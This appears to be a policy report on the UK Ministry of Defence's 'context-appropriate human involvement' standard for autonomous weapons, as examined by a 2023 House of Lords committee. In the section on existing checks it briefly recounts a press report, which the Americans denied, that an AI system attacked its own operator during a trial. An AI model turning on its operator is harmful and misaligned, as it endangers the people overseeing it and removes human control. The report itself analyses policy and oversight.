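# The UK Ministry of Defence's case for its autonomous weapons policy before the House of Lords inquiry

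## The policy, the inquiry and the law behind them

In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, spent most of the year examining how the United Kingdom intends to use artificial intelligence in weapons. The Ministry of Defence had published its policy the summer before. The policy's central promise was that any weapon able to find and attack targets on its own would have "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry and the committee agreed that someone should be in charge when machines fight, but they disagreed about whether the promise was precise enough to bind anyone, that is, whether an officer, a weapons designer or a foreign government could read it and name a single weapon, or way of using one, that Britain had ruled out.

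### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone that circles over an area until its sensors match something to a target profile, and then dives on it, is an AWS, but a missile that flies to coordinates a person typed in is not. States have never agreed on a definition, and the British government has declined to adopt one of its own, a position the Ministry of Defence restated in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). When the committee called for evidence in March 2023, Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* (2023) described the subject as weapons that work with "little to no human intervention", a description broad enough to include many weapons that still involve some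 human intervention.

This dispute dates from 2018, when an earlier Lords committee, on AI in general, urged the government to bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with those of other countries. The government did not take up the recommendation. After the Lords pressed it again, it adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022). Those definitions did not cover the term "autonomous weapons".

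Instead of a line between autonomous weapons and all others, the ministry offers a scale. It appears in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and has five steps:

1. Human operated.
2. Operator assistance: the system helps the operator.
3. Task autonomy: the operator starts a pre-set task and the system carries it out independently.
4. Conditional autonomy: the operator selects an action, which the system performs under supervision and in specified conditions.
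5. Highly autonomous: the system makes its own decisions within goals that humans have defined.

The scale covers all kinds of military machines and has no threshold at which a weapon becomes unacceptable. The ministry added only that the right level of oversight depends on the system's design, the mission and the setting.

Real weapons are hard to place on the scale. One example is Phalanx, the gun that many warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, grouped it with the bottom two steps, on the ground that a human operator makes or authorises the decision. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a member of the committee, told the Lords that Phalanx can also run as a completely automated system, identifying targets and opening fire by itself (Hansard, 2024). Both can be right, because the gun moves most of the way up the scale when its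 crew changes the mode. This is a point in the ministry's favour, since a rule that sorts weapons by type would misclassify Phalanx in one of its modes. But a rule based on context can only sort weapons if it specifies what each context allows.

### The law already in force

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, applies to them as it does to other weapons. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence policy statement at the centre of the dispute, names four core principles of that law without defining them. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Necessity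 allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids inflicting suffering beyond what that purpose requires.

Distinction is at least partly a problem of recognition, which sensors and software may handle well or badly. Proportionality requires someone to judge whether destroying a bridge at a particular moment is worth the lives of the people driving across it. If a weapon picks its own target an hour after launch, the person who launched it must have made that judgement in advance, about a target nobody had yet seen. In practice, the meaning of any phrase like "human involvement" is how much that person needs to know beforehand about the weapon and the place.

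Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state to review each new weapon as it studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". In Britain, serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, part of the ministry, conduct these reviews. The defence minister Baroness Goldie (2022) told the Lords in the written answer *Autonomous Weapons* that their findings feed into the instructions for using the weapon. The ministry therefore judges the legality of weapons it wants for itself. Its lawyers can only apply existing law, so an Article 36 review can't impose a minimum level of human control if the law doesn't set one.

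New law could come through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2017 its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, and in 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. The House of Lords Liaison Committee noted that by late 2022 the group still had no consensus on how to define these weapons or legislate on them. In October 2022 Britain joined a statement by 70 states at the UN General Assembly that called for agreed international rules, including prohibitions. But the Ministry of Defence named the expert group as its "primary avenue" for discussion.

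The CCW decides by consensus, so a text passes only when no state objects. One government can therefore block an agreement, or make the others accept weaker wording in return for its assent. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, for example, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), and the conference settled for a pledge to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The time allowed is two years, according to Farge (2026) in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The result may be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

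The consensus rule does not always produce deadlock. Eleven weeks earlier, 128 states meeting in Geneva had reached consensus on a document that could lead to future rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). But a government that accepts such a document may still oppose a treaty, and the rule gives it a new chance to block agreement at every stage.

### What the ministry promised in June 2022

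The Ministry of Defence published the strategy and the policy statement together on 15 June 2022. In the strategy, the ministry aimed to become the most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation in the world for its size. It set four objectives: to prepare itself for AI, to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British defence AI industry, and to shape how AI develops globally. More than 200 AI research and development programmes were already under way across defence.

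*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* is the companion piece on doing this lawfully and ethically. Most of it concerns AI in general, from payroll to the battlefield, while a page and an annex cover weapons. The ministry declined to rule out AI in weapons but insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Its two examples of such involvement were real-time supervision by a person and control through the limits that people set on how the system operates.

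The second example covers far more than most readers would guess from the words "human involvement". The ministry's illustration was a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that detect and fire faster than any sailor could react. People are involved because they choose the settings, although nobody decides on each shot. This seems sensible for a warship in open water, but the same wording could also cover a drone ordered to search a town for a day, unless the ministry rules that out elsewhere.

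In the annex the ministry added a pledge that sounds much firmer, saying that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". It did not define "fully autonomous" there. It gave the pledge as its answer to the prospect of weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, which it called unacceptable. The pledge is therefore only as precise as the term "context-appropriate". When a peer asked whether the pledge still held, the ministry replied that its position was "clear and unchanged". It then promised human involvement whenever it deployed "autonomous weapon systems", a term for which it had no official definition.

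Alongside the weapons policy the ministry set out five ethical principles for all its AI, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts:

- **Human-centricity:** the ministry must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, across its whole life cycle. "People" here includes the targets of military action.
- **Responsibility:** identifiable humans must answer for what a system does, with "clearly defined means" of human control.
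- **Understanding:** the people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must act in advance against unintended biases and harms.
- **Reliability:** systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

These are policy, and the Ministry of Defence said explicitly that they do not change existing legal obligations. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still presents them as the basis of its approach, and in 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a more detailed set of internal directives.

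The principle of responsibility poses a problem for the weapons policy because it requires the ministry to give a "clear and consistent articulation" of how humans exercise control and of the limits of that control. The term "context-appropriate" doesn't provide this until someone specifies what is appropriate in each context. The ministry had a panel of outside experts on AI ethics who might have helped, including academics and the head of Article 36, a campaign group named after the legal provision. By the ministry's own account, the panel had no part in making the policy on autonomous weapons.

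In September 2022 a peer asked the ministry, in a written question in the Lords, how it would elaborate the phrase so that officers had operational guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Goldie answered on 20 September that officials were "exploring processes" for delivering the policy, and that this would include "further elaboration of the concept". Three months after publishing the policy, the ministry was still working out what its firm commitment required. Departments often announce a policy before they write the detailed rules, but the rules in JSP 936 came only in 2024, and the committee did its work in the meantime.

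### The committee and its powers

The House of Lords usually appoints four special inquiry committees at a time, each to study one subject for about a year. Members propose the subjects, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee chooses among them. Lord Clement-Jones proposed AI in weapon systems, one of 20 proposals for 2023, and the Liaison Committee recommended it in December 2022. By then the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign had criticised the ministry for not explaining how it would determine "context-appropriate human involvement". The questions suggested for the inquiry included whether the policy statement was a sufficient safeguard and whether existing IHL was enough.

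The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023, with 13 members and a deadline of 30 November (Hansard, 2023). Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party group), chaired it. The members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary; Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces who also advised three companies with an interest in military AI; and the Bishop of Coventry. Two specialist advisers, Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, helped with technical matters. The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023).

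The House authorised the committee to "send for persons, papers and records", though in practice witnesses come voluntarily. The 2017 edition of the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* treats a formal summons as a last resort, for a witness who has refused repeated invitations and whose evidence is vital. Anyone who defies a summons risks a finding of contempt.

This power does not cover members of the House of Commons. Under a Commons standing order, an MP whom a Lords committee asks to give evidence may attend "if the Member think fit". James Cartlidge, then defence procurement minister, was an MP, so the committee could invite him but not order him to attend.

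It had no power to change the policy either, though it could get the ministry to explain itself in public and on the record. Governments have undertaken to answer Lords reports in writing, within two months if possible, but they need not agree with them. The House can then debate the report on a motion to "take note" of it, which commits nobody to anything. The committee ceases to exist once it has reported, so it cannot call the minister back to ask about the reply.

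The main events ran as follows:

- **7 September 2023:** the ministry gives oral evidence to the committee.
- **1 December 2023:** the committee publishes its report, *Proceed with Caution*, a date listed in UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems*.
- **21 February 2024:** the government replies, nearly three weeks past the two-month mark, going by the date in UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024).
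- **19 April 2024:** the House of Lords debates the report.

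## The Ministry's case: human involvement and existing law are enough

The Ministry of Defence sent three witnesses to the committee on 7 September 2023: James Cartlidge, the procurement minister; Paul Lincoln, the department's second most senior civil servant, who answered to ministers for carrying out the AI strategy; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of Strategic Command, which handles much of the military's work on AI. They made two main claims, recorded in the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). They said people exercise judgement over every British weapon, as long as you count what people do over the weapon's whole life and not just when it fires. They also said existing law already forbids a weapon without human involvement, so a new law against it is unnecessary.

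### What counts as human involvement

In a written answer before the inquiry, the Ministry of Defence had promised to keep people involved "across the system lifecycle from development to deployment". Lincoln told the committee that people can, for example, set the policy, design the weapon, write its rules of engagement (the instructions on when and how forces may use it) or turn the weapon on and off. No particular combination is compulsory. He said there was "no single set of things" and described the process as iterative.

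The best reason for counting the earlier stages is that the last person in the chain is often badly placed to decide. Lincoln pointed out that a soldier who is cold, wet, tired and hungry is more likely to make mistakes. A sailor with two seconds to approve a shot can't exercise much judgement either, whereas the engineers may have spent months deciding what the gun can shoot at.

Cartlidge's main example was Phalanx, the warship gun. Humans are involved at two points. Engineers program it in advance with the scenarios it will respond to and strict limits on its targets, and the commanding officer turns it on if a threat justifies it. Cartlidge said that a gun able to "just choose to come on and engage" would be fully autonomous, and that Phalanx isn't, because someone has to turn it on. The example works well because the captain knows most of what matters. The gun has a short range, the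 crew can watch the sky around the ship, and few things look like a missile coming in at high speed.

Cartlidge himself raised a harder case, the anti-tank mine. Once soldiers have laid it, a passing vehicle sets it off, and he accepted that it could be called autonomous at that point. All the human involvement comes earlier. Designers built the mine for a specific purpose, commanders decided where to use it under their rules of engagement, and British troops, Lincoln added, put up signs to mark the minefield. By this standard, people can be involved in an attack that happens weeks after they have left, on a vehicle they never saw. The example also fits poorly with the Ministry's view that general law is enough, because the CCW restricts landmines specifically.

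Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a member of the committee, then asked whether a person's order to release a defensive drone swarm would be enough human involvement. In his near-future scenario, an enemy attacks Britain with a swarm of, say, 100,000 small drones, and the defending drones, once released, decide for themselves how to fight them. Cartlidge called this hypothetical, but said that the programmers would set very tight parameters for the drones and that, if the swarm stayed within them and was not fully autonomous, "arguably it would therefore be compatible". Fairfax objected that his drones *were* fully autonomous once released. Lincoln returned to the life cycle and the design parameters, and offered what he thought was a more realistic example, the American-supplied Patriot missile system in Ukraine, which has to stop incoming Russian attacks with a speed and precision that people can't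 match.

This amounts to a qualified yes. One order with tight parameters may be enough, even for a weapon that makes all its later decisions alone. That seems reasonable for drones fighting other drones over open sea, and Fairfax had made his case easy by choosing an example in which both sides were unmanned. It is much less obviously reasonable over a city, where falling wreckage and missed shots can kill people. The witnesses never said how tight the parameters had to be, such as how large an area a swarm could cover or for how long. Phalanx's range and its place on a ship set many of its limits, but someone has to choose the limits for a swarm.

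Fairfax had also asked whether defensive systems might be more acceptable than offensive ones. Most of the ministry's examples were defensive, so it could easily have made this distinction. Instead, Cartlidge replied that every capability must comply with the same law, and Lincoln warned against drawing "a binary conclusion". Consistent with this, Cartlidge also named Brimstone, a missile that British aircraft fire at ground targets, as a weapon with elements of autonomy.

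### The argument against new law

The ministry's legal argument has four steps:

1. IHL binds the use of every weapon. Lincoln called it "technology agnostic", and Cartlidge said that its principles, which he dated back more than 150 years, govern how people fight and not which machines they use.
2. A weapon without human involvement would breach that law. Cartlidge thought most countries would regard such weapons as unlawful "by their very nature". Lincoln's reason was that no human would be accountable for what they did.
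3. Fully autonomous weapons are therefore already unlawful, and Britain has none and does not intend to have any.
4. Extra rules would restrain only the states that obey them.

The witnesses stated the first two steps, and the third follows from them. They mostly left the fourth for the committee to infer. Cartlidge came closest to stating it when he doubted that the world needed "an amendment to articles or anything like that" and said it needed other actors to recognise the consequences of "nefarious action".

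The argument depends heavily on its second step. None of the four principles of IHL mentions human involvement, and a machine might conceivably respect distinction and proportionality in a particular attack without human supervision. The ministry has a good reply, which is that legal duties fall on people and a court cannot try a drone. This shows that someone must be responsible, but not how much that person must know or control, which a new rule might settle.

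Fairfax asked whether a weapon that complied with IHL but had no human involvement would still be ruled out. Answering yes would have made human involvement a separate requirement on top of the law, whereas answering no would have made it optional for any machine that performed well enough. Cartlidge did neither, and said that Fairfax was describing a fully autonomous weapon. When Fairfax replied that Phalanx is like that once someone has turned it on, Cartlidge said that human involvement was what kept Phalanx out of that category. In the ministry's view, the case Fairfax described can't arise, because human involvement is part of what makes a weapon lawful.

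This makes the forbidden category very small, because people design every weapon and Lincoln counted design as human involvement. Cartlidge offered one candidate, the gun that turns itself on, but engineers would have designed that gun too, and would presumably have given it parameters. Neither witness explained why the engineers' work would count as human involvement for Phalanx but not for that gun.

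The pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons has the same weakness. In 2023 an MP asked Cartlidge in the Commons to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. Forces News reported that he did not agree, said the ministry did "not rule out incorporating AI within weapon systems", and repeated the pledge. He told the Lords the same in September, and said that public anxiety was about a heavily armed robot "rampaging with no control", which he hoped was a long way off. No competent army wants a weapon like that, so the ministry gives up very little by promising not to build one.

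The witnesses thought this looseness was a strength. Cartlidge advised the committee to be wary of getting "too tight in definitions, or too specific in policy", because AI would eventually affect everything. In written evidence quoted in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the ministry warned that a narrow definition "could become quickly outdated" and might hinder international talks.

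When Lord Hamilton asked whether Britain needed extra regulation, Cartlidge answered that IHL was "the best way to regulate this internationally", largely because countries understand it and agree on it. He defended existing law and the CCW as the forum for discussion, but never explicitly said that Britain would reject a treaty. The defence of existing law continued after the change of government in 2024. When an MP asked the Labour minister Luke Pollard in June 2025 about the adequacy of regulations on autonomous weapons, he also pointed to compliance with IHL, according to Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

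Lord Browne, the former Defence Secretary, criticised the choice of the CCW as the forum, saying that its talks had stalled and that Russia had used the consensus rule as "an effective veto". More than 90 countries favoured a binding instrument, and the UN Secretary-General wanted states to conclude one by 2026. Browne asked what Britain planned to do that autumn in the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over Russia's objection. Cartlidge replied that the CCW had been an effective forum, that Russia made things difficult and that the year's sessions were making progress, but he said nothing specific about the General Assembly. Browne also wanted autonomous weapons on the agenda of the government's AI safety summit, but Cartlidge had already told the committee that the summit would not cover defence.

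There is a real case for requiring consensus, because a treaty won't bind the big military powers if they refuse to sign it. But requiring consensus fits badly with the ministry's argument that states like Russia would ignore new rules, since it lets Russia block those rules altogether.

Lord Clement-Jones asked why Britain had not put its ethical principles for military AI into an international agreement. Cartlidge spoke at length about Ukraine and about Sweden joining NATO. Clement-Jones said he didn't disagree with any of it, but that it hadn't answered the question. Lincoln replied more directly that NATO had its own AI principles, that the Americans and the French had ethics panels, and that Britain had promoted its approach at a summit in The Hague that February. These were all voluntary arrangements, mostly among allies.

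### The duty to keep ahead

Cartlidge said the ministry had "an ethical duty to our people", including those in the armed forces, to pursue the capabilities that would let Britain outcompete its adversaries. He treated military advantage as part of the ethical case, not as something to weigh against it. He said his most moving experience in the job was meeting Ukrainian civilians on Salisbury Plain, including a builder, a management consultant and a couple of teachers, who had six weeks of training before they went to fight in trenches. The ministry was right to say that a government also makes a moral choice when it sends people like this into battle with worse weapons than it could have given them.

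He also had a strategic reason, which was that Britain can't match the largest powers in numbers of troops, but uncrewed systems can supply some of the missing mass. Fairfax had mentioned Replicator, a drone swarm programme that the United States had announced the month before, and Cartlidge thought it followed the same logic, although he hadn't seen the details. He assumed that Russia was investing in military AI and that armed groups would get hold of it. One precedent he cited was a boat full of explosives that Houthi forces in Yemen had used to damage a Saudi frigate.

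Most of the pressure on the witnesses came from members who thought the ministry's rules were too loose, but Lord Houghton, the former head of the armed forces, worried that they would be too strict. He argued that autonomous weapons are most useful when commanders take the most risk in using them, and that Britain might "run scared" of that risk while its opponents, many of them not states, wouldn't care about it. He asked whether the committee should recommend "some sort of slack" in the regulations.

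Cartlidge was sympathetic and said "we must not restrict our ability to respond", but he still treated international law as the limit and declined to suggest recommendations. Copinger-Symes said that IHL "does not ask us to lose", and Lincoln agreed that the law already balances military necessity against humanity. This is probably the ministry's most persuasive answer to both sides, because IHL was written for people trying to win wars and an army can obey it without giving up much that it should want.

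The government repeated the competitive argument in its February 2024 reply, describing potential adversaries as "unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. The argument explains why the ministry dislikes rules in general, but it can't show that any particular rule would deprive Britain of an advantage. For instance, a limit on how long a weapon may search a town for targets would not slow down Phalanx.

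### Whether the existing checks can cope with AI

Existing law is enough only if the checks that apply it work on weapons that contain AI. Hamilton raised a press report, which the Americans had denied, that an AI system had attacked its own operator in a trial. He asked what the ministry would do if this happened in one of its simulators. Lincoln replied that "although this is a novel technology, our approach is not novel". The ministry would put an AI weapon through the same stages as any other: a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe), trials, rules of engagement and an Article 36 review. Copinger-Symes added that after a serious incident the forces would stop using all similar systems until they understood the cause.

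Clement-Jones was surprised to hear this from a department that had written ethical principles specifically for AI, since AI would not need them if it were like any other technology. Cartlidge immediately conceded that AI in weapons raised specific issues. Lincoln clarified that the risks were new but that some things, including the safety case and the law, stayed the same. This position is sensible but more modest than the ministry's original one, and it leaves open whether existing procedures can detect the new risks.

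Bias was one such risk. Copinger-Symes described a system that learns to recognise enemy tanks from pictures taken mostly against dark green European countryside, and so may fail in a desert. The ministry could fill the gap with synthetic data, meaning artificial pictures of the same tank in other landscapes and camouflage. Lincoln said that pictures of military vehicles in civilian use could help a system distinguish military from civilian use. Browne objected that people with biases make synthetic data too, and that generative AI could make the problem worse. Copinger-Symes agreed that eliminating bias was impossible and said the ministry could only control for the biases it knew about. In September 2023 most of the ministry's recognition systems for military use were still in research and development, so it had little experience of using them in the field.

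Browne then asked whether a "black box", a system whose inner workings even its builders don't understand, could pass an Article 36 review. Lincoln said that people needed to understand how a weapon operates and the "safe and repeatable steps" it would take, and that the weapon had to be demonstrably reliable. This doesn't quite answer the question, because engineers can test a neural network thousands of times and know how often it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle without knowing why. A black box can pass if reliability is enough, but much of modern AI fails if reviewers need to understand the mechanism.

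Browne also asked when Britain would resume publishing the outcomes of these reviews, as he said it once had and the Americans still did. Cartlidge said that publication was subject to national security. He could not say how long reviews take and doubted that the ministry had a database of average times. Officials had assured him, however, that an urgent case could go through very quickly and a complex weapon could take far longer.

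The witnesses also discussed weapons that keep learning after deployment. Lincoln said that Britain was not in this position, but that if machine learning led a weapon to do something "substantially different", it would have to go back through the Article 36 process. Copinger-Symes said the ministry was already looking at how to make such checks in the field, but admitted, "We are probably not there yet". An Article 36 review is based on the weapon as it was when the lawyers examined it. If the weapon later changes by itself, someone has to notice the change and stop using the weapon before a second review can help.

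The ministry's plans for faster buying would add to this problem. Cartlidge wanted to bring equipment into service when it was about 70% of the way to the ideal, then improve it. Lincoln gave three years as the target for software projects. This is a good way to keep up with technology, but it also means many more updates to weapons that have already passed their review, and the witnesses did not say which updates would trigger a new review.

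The Bishop of Coventry asked how the ministry turned its ethical principles into practice. Lincoln said that officials were writing a joint service publication, an internal rulebook against which the ministry can check its own conduct. It would require developers to build the principles into their systems and carry out a hazard analysis, and there would be a process to verify this. The publication became JSP 936 the following year. The bishop also wondered whether the ethics panel could do more, and Lincoln said the ministry could reflect on that. The panel had met five times since March 2021. At its sixth meeting, eight days after the hearing, members discussed "AI Ethics Implementation Use Cases", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023).

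The witnesses promised to write to the committee with the detailed steps of an Article 36 review, and to try to include worked cases and any figures on timing. They were also to send an account of the ethics panel's work and a list of Britain's international activities. Cartlidge had found NATO's definition of "autonomous" by the end of the session, but it was long, so he offered to send that as well.

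Cartlidge's follow-up, *Letter from James Cartlidge MP Minister of State for Defence Procurement* (2023), is dated 13 November, more than nine weeks after the hearing. He sent a second letter the same day in reply to further questions from the AI in Weapon Systems Committee. On 28 November, three days before its own report came out, the committee published *Annex 1 to letter from James Cartlidge MP* (2023) and *Annex 2 to letter from James Cartlidge MP* (2023), which together make up JSP 398, the armed forces' manual on rules of engagement. According to Lincoln, these rules are one of the places where people exercise control over a weapon.

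## The committee's case and the government's answer

The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, said that autonomous weapons might be faster and more accurate than existing ones and could reduce casualties. The committee wanted the ministry to fund enough research to find out, but complained that the ministry had not lived up to its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible".

The government replied in February 2024 in Command Paper 1023. The Ministry of Defence reprinted all 36 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations, answered them in groups, and ended by saying that the overall message of the committee's report "mirrors the MOD's approach to AI adoption". Many of the answers begin by agreeing with the committee. The ministry was firmest in rejecting a definition of autonomous weapons and an international instrument, the two proposals that would have given outsiders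 an agreed text to hold Britain to.

### A definition of autonomous weapons

The committee thought that Britain needed to define autonomous weapons before it could make meaningful policy on them or take a full part in international talks. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further input from its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying or engaging a target.

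The ministry should have recognised the first definition, which matches almost word for word the description of an AWS in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a paper that Britain co-sponsored with Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United States at the CCW's expert group in March 2023. The campaign group Article 36 (2023) quoted that description and objected to the word "lethal", because death is a possible result of using a weapon and not a characteristic of the weapon.

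At the September hearing, Cartlidge had also read out the American definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" by itself, even if a person supervises it and can override it. He called the definition helpful, and Lincoln told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that having one was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it wasn't too constraining.

The Americans apply their wording to "autonomous" weapons, while the committee applied very similar wording to "fully autonomous" ones. The label matters because Britain's pledge is about fully autonomous weapons. Here is how the three meanings apply to weapons that came up at the hearing, going by the wording alone:

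| Weapon | Committee: fully autonomous? | United States: autonomous? | Ministry: fully autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No, because someone turns it on |
| Anti-tank mine | Arguably, if reacting to a vehicle counts as identifying and selecting it | Arguably, if reacting to a vehicle counts as selecting it | No, because people design it and decide where to lay it |
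| Released drone swarm | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if its programmers set tight parameters |

(The word "lethal" leaves some doubt about machines that only shoot at other machines, which is another reason to drop it.)

Under the committee's definition, Britain already has a fully autonomous weapon on its warships, so the pledge that it has none would become false the day the ministry adopted that definition. Ministers would have to say that Britain has such weapons and explain how it limits them. That would be more awkward in Parliament but more informative. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, had told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee about the same confusion between allies. At times, he said, either Britain or the United States would say that it used certain systems only under human supervision, while the other said that it didn't have them and never would, though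 both were talking about the same systems. He added that the two countries' definitions had since changed.

The government refused to adopt any definition of autonomous weapons "at this time" because, it said, people in the debate tended to treat an official definition as "the starting point for a new legal instrument" banning certain weapons. It called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's definition was based on what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls its users put on it. A ban using that definition might cover a weapon that its users had prevented from ever acting autonomously. The government did not argue that a definition would undermine the pledge.

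The fear of a ban had some basis. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that her organisation wanted a broad definition from which to build new rules. But under her scheme most of the weapons within the definition, including mines and ships' air defences, would stay legal, with limits on where, for how long and against what armed forces could use them. She wanted to prohibit only unpredictable weapons and those that attack people. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who has worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, likewise told the committee that the campaign was not asking anybody to give up missile defences. Any ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would also need Britain's consent, and a treaty made elsewhere would bind only the states that joined it. Adopting a definition therefore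 risked political pressure on the government, which is a real problem but a much smaller one than losing the weapons.

Lubell offered better reasons for not rushing to define autonomous weapons. Many of the proposed definitions would cover radar-homing missiles from the 1980s. A landmine is autonomous but stupid, while a supervised AI system may raise all the problems people worry about without being autonomous. Autonomy belongs to particular functions rather than whole weapons, and the technology changes so fast that a definition may soon miss new systems. He would rather clarify how much human supervision the law requires for any weapon, though he agreed that a treaty on one category of weapons would have to define that category.

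The committee's "partially autonomous" category partly addresses Lubell's point about functions. But it has no lower limit, so it might include almost any modern guided missile. Lubell's alternative doesn't help the ministry much either, because the ministry had not said how much supervision was enough.

Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, thought the government had made a good start. He called Britain "a bit of an international outlier" on the definition, but said that "context-appropriate human involvement" might gain support abroad once it was clearly defined. This seems right, because Britain could manage without a definition of the weapon if it had a precise standard for using it, although in early 2024 it had neither a definition nor such a standard.

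### An international instrument

The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It did not insist on a treaty, and the summary UK Parliament published with the report allowed for non-binding measures that clarify existing law. But the committee wanted the instrument to prohibit weapons that fail to comply with IHL, and it wanted states to agree on criteria for compliance centred on "human moral agency". It said Britain should lead the effort.

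The government answered that IHL was already effective and that the CCW's expert group was the right forum, and listed what it had done there. The draft articles of March 2023 would prevent autonomous weapons that could not "by their nature" be used lawfully, and they included measures on accountability. In May 2023 Britain and 51 other states jointly stated that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons. That November Britain joined the consensus on a new mandate for the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

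The government was willing to discuss the elements of an instrument but not to call for one. The committee and the government were closer in substance than this suggests, since both wanted to prohibit weapons that can't comply with IHL. That prohibition would add little by itself, because using such weapons is already unlawful. The new part would be the criteria, which might set, for instance, how much a commander must know about an area before releasing a weapon over it.

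Even the modest British approach of clarifying the law would take a lot of work. Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international lawyer at Oxford, told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that states still needed to settle whether an army can violate the ban on attacking civilians through recklessness or only intentionally. This matters a great deal for autonomous weapons because nobody intends a malfunction. Taniel Yusef, who works with the UK campaign against killer robots, criticised one of the draft articles for suggesting that armies warn civilians. She thought it shifted responsibility onto the people in danger by leaving them to get out of the way.

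The group's later work has stayed close to the British draft on this point. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) contains a prohibition on autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL".

The committee also asked how Britain would put its ethical principles and the draft articles into practice at home. The government "entirely" agreed and promised to shortly publish a rulebook called *Dependable AI in Defence*, the joint service publication that Lincoln had described at the hearing. It did not explain in its reply how Britain would implement the draft articles, so in practice it accepted only half of the recommendation.

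### Human control and weapons that learn

The government accepted the committee's recommendations on human control, at least in words. The committee wanted people to have control at every stage of a weapon's life cycle, especially over selecting and attacking targets, and to have "meaningful human control" over every AI-enabled AWS that Britain deployed. The government adopted the campaigners' phrase but kept its own standard, saying it was already committed to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement".

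The government did say that an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system "might warrant a greater degree of autonomous functioning" than would be right in a complex urban environment. This is useful, but an officer who wants to send drones over a town learns only that they should have less autonomy than a ship's gun. The committee had listed factors that a minimum standard would need to cover, such as how transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and where and for how long it operates. But it called setting a standard difficult and didn't propose a minimum either.

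The government also counted what people do after an attack, including reporting and investigating it, as a form of human control. Although an investigation can make later attacks safer, it comes too late to control the attack being investigated.

This reflects a disagreement about what human control is for. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, told the committee that IHL requires it today because machines make mistakes. He could imagine a weapon that was certain to choose and hit its target lawfully, though no such weapon exists. On his view, the need for control shrinks as machines improve. The committee's appeal to moral agency suggests that a person should make the decision even if a machine would have got it right. The government agreed with the committee that accountability can't pass to a machine, but that position is compatible with either view.

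The government accepted a recommendation to train operators well enough to override a weapon, adding only that they would not need a software engineer's knowledge. It was also exploring licences for military AI operators. A story that Nolan told the committee suggests that training may not be enough. On an exercise, a navy pilot chose to fire a dummy missile. A simple automatic system in the aircraft detected a blockage in the firing tube and switched to another tube, which held a live missile. This changed the result even though the pilot had made the right decision. Nolan also admitted that, despite 25 years as a programmer, she had put a bug into her own code the week before by following ChatGPT's advice.

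The committee wanted the government to show Parliament an effective system for legally reviewing weapons that keep learning after deployment, including thresholds that would trigger a new review. The government accepted the principle, saying that another review "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed the nature of a weapon. It conceded that its existing process would have to adapt, but did not give the thresholds that would have made the principle testable.

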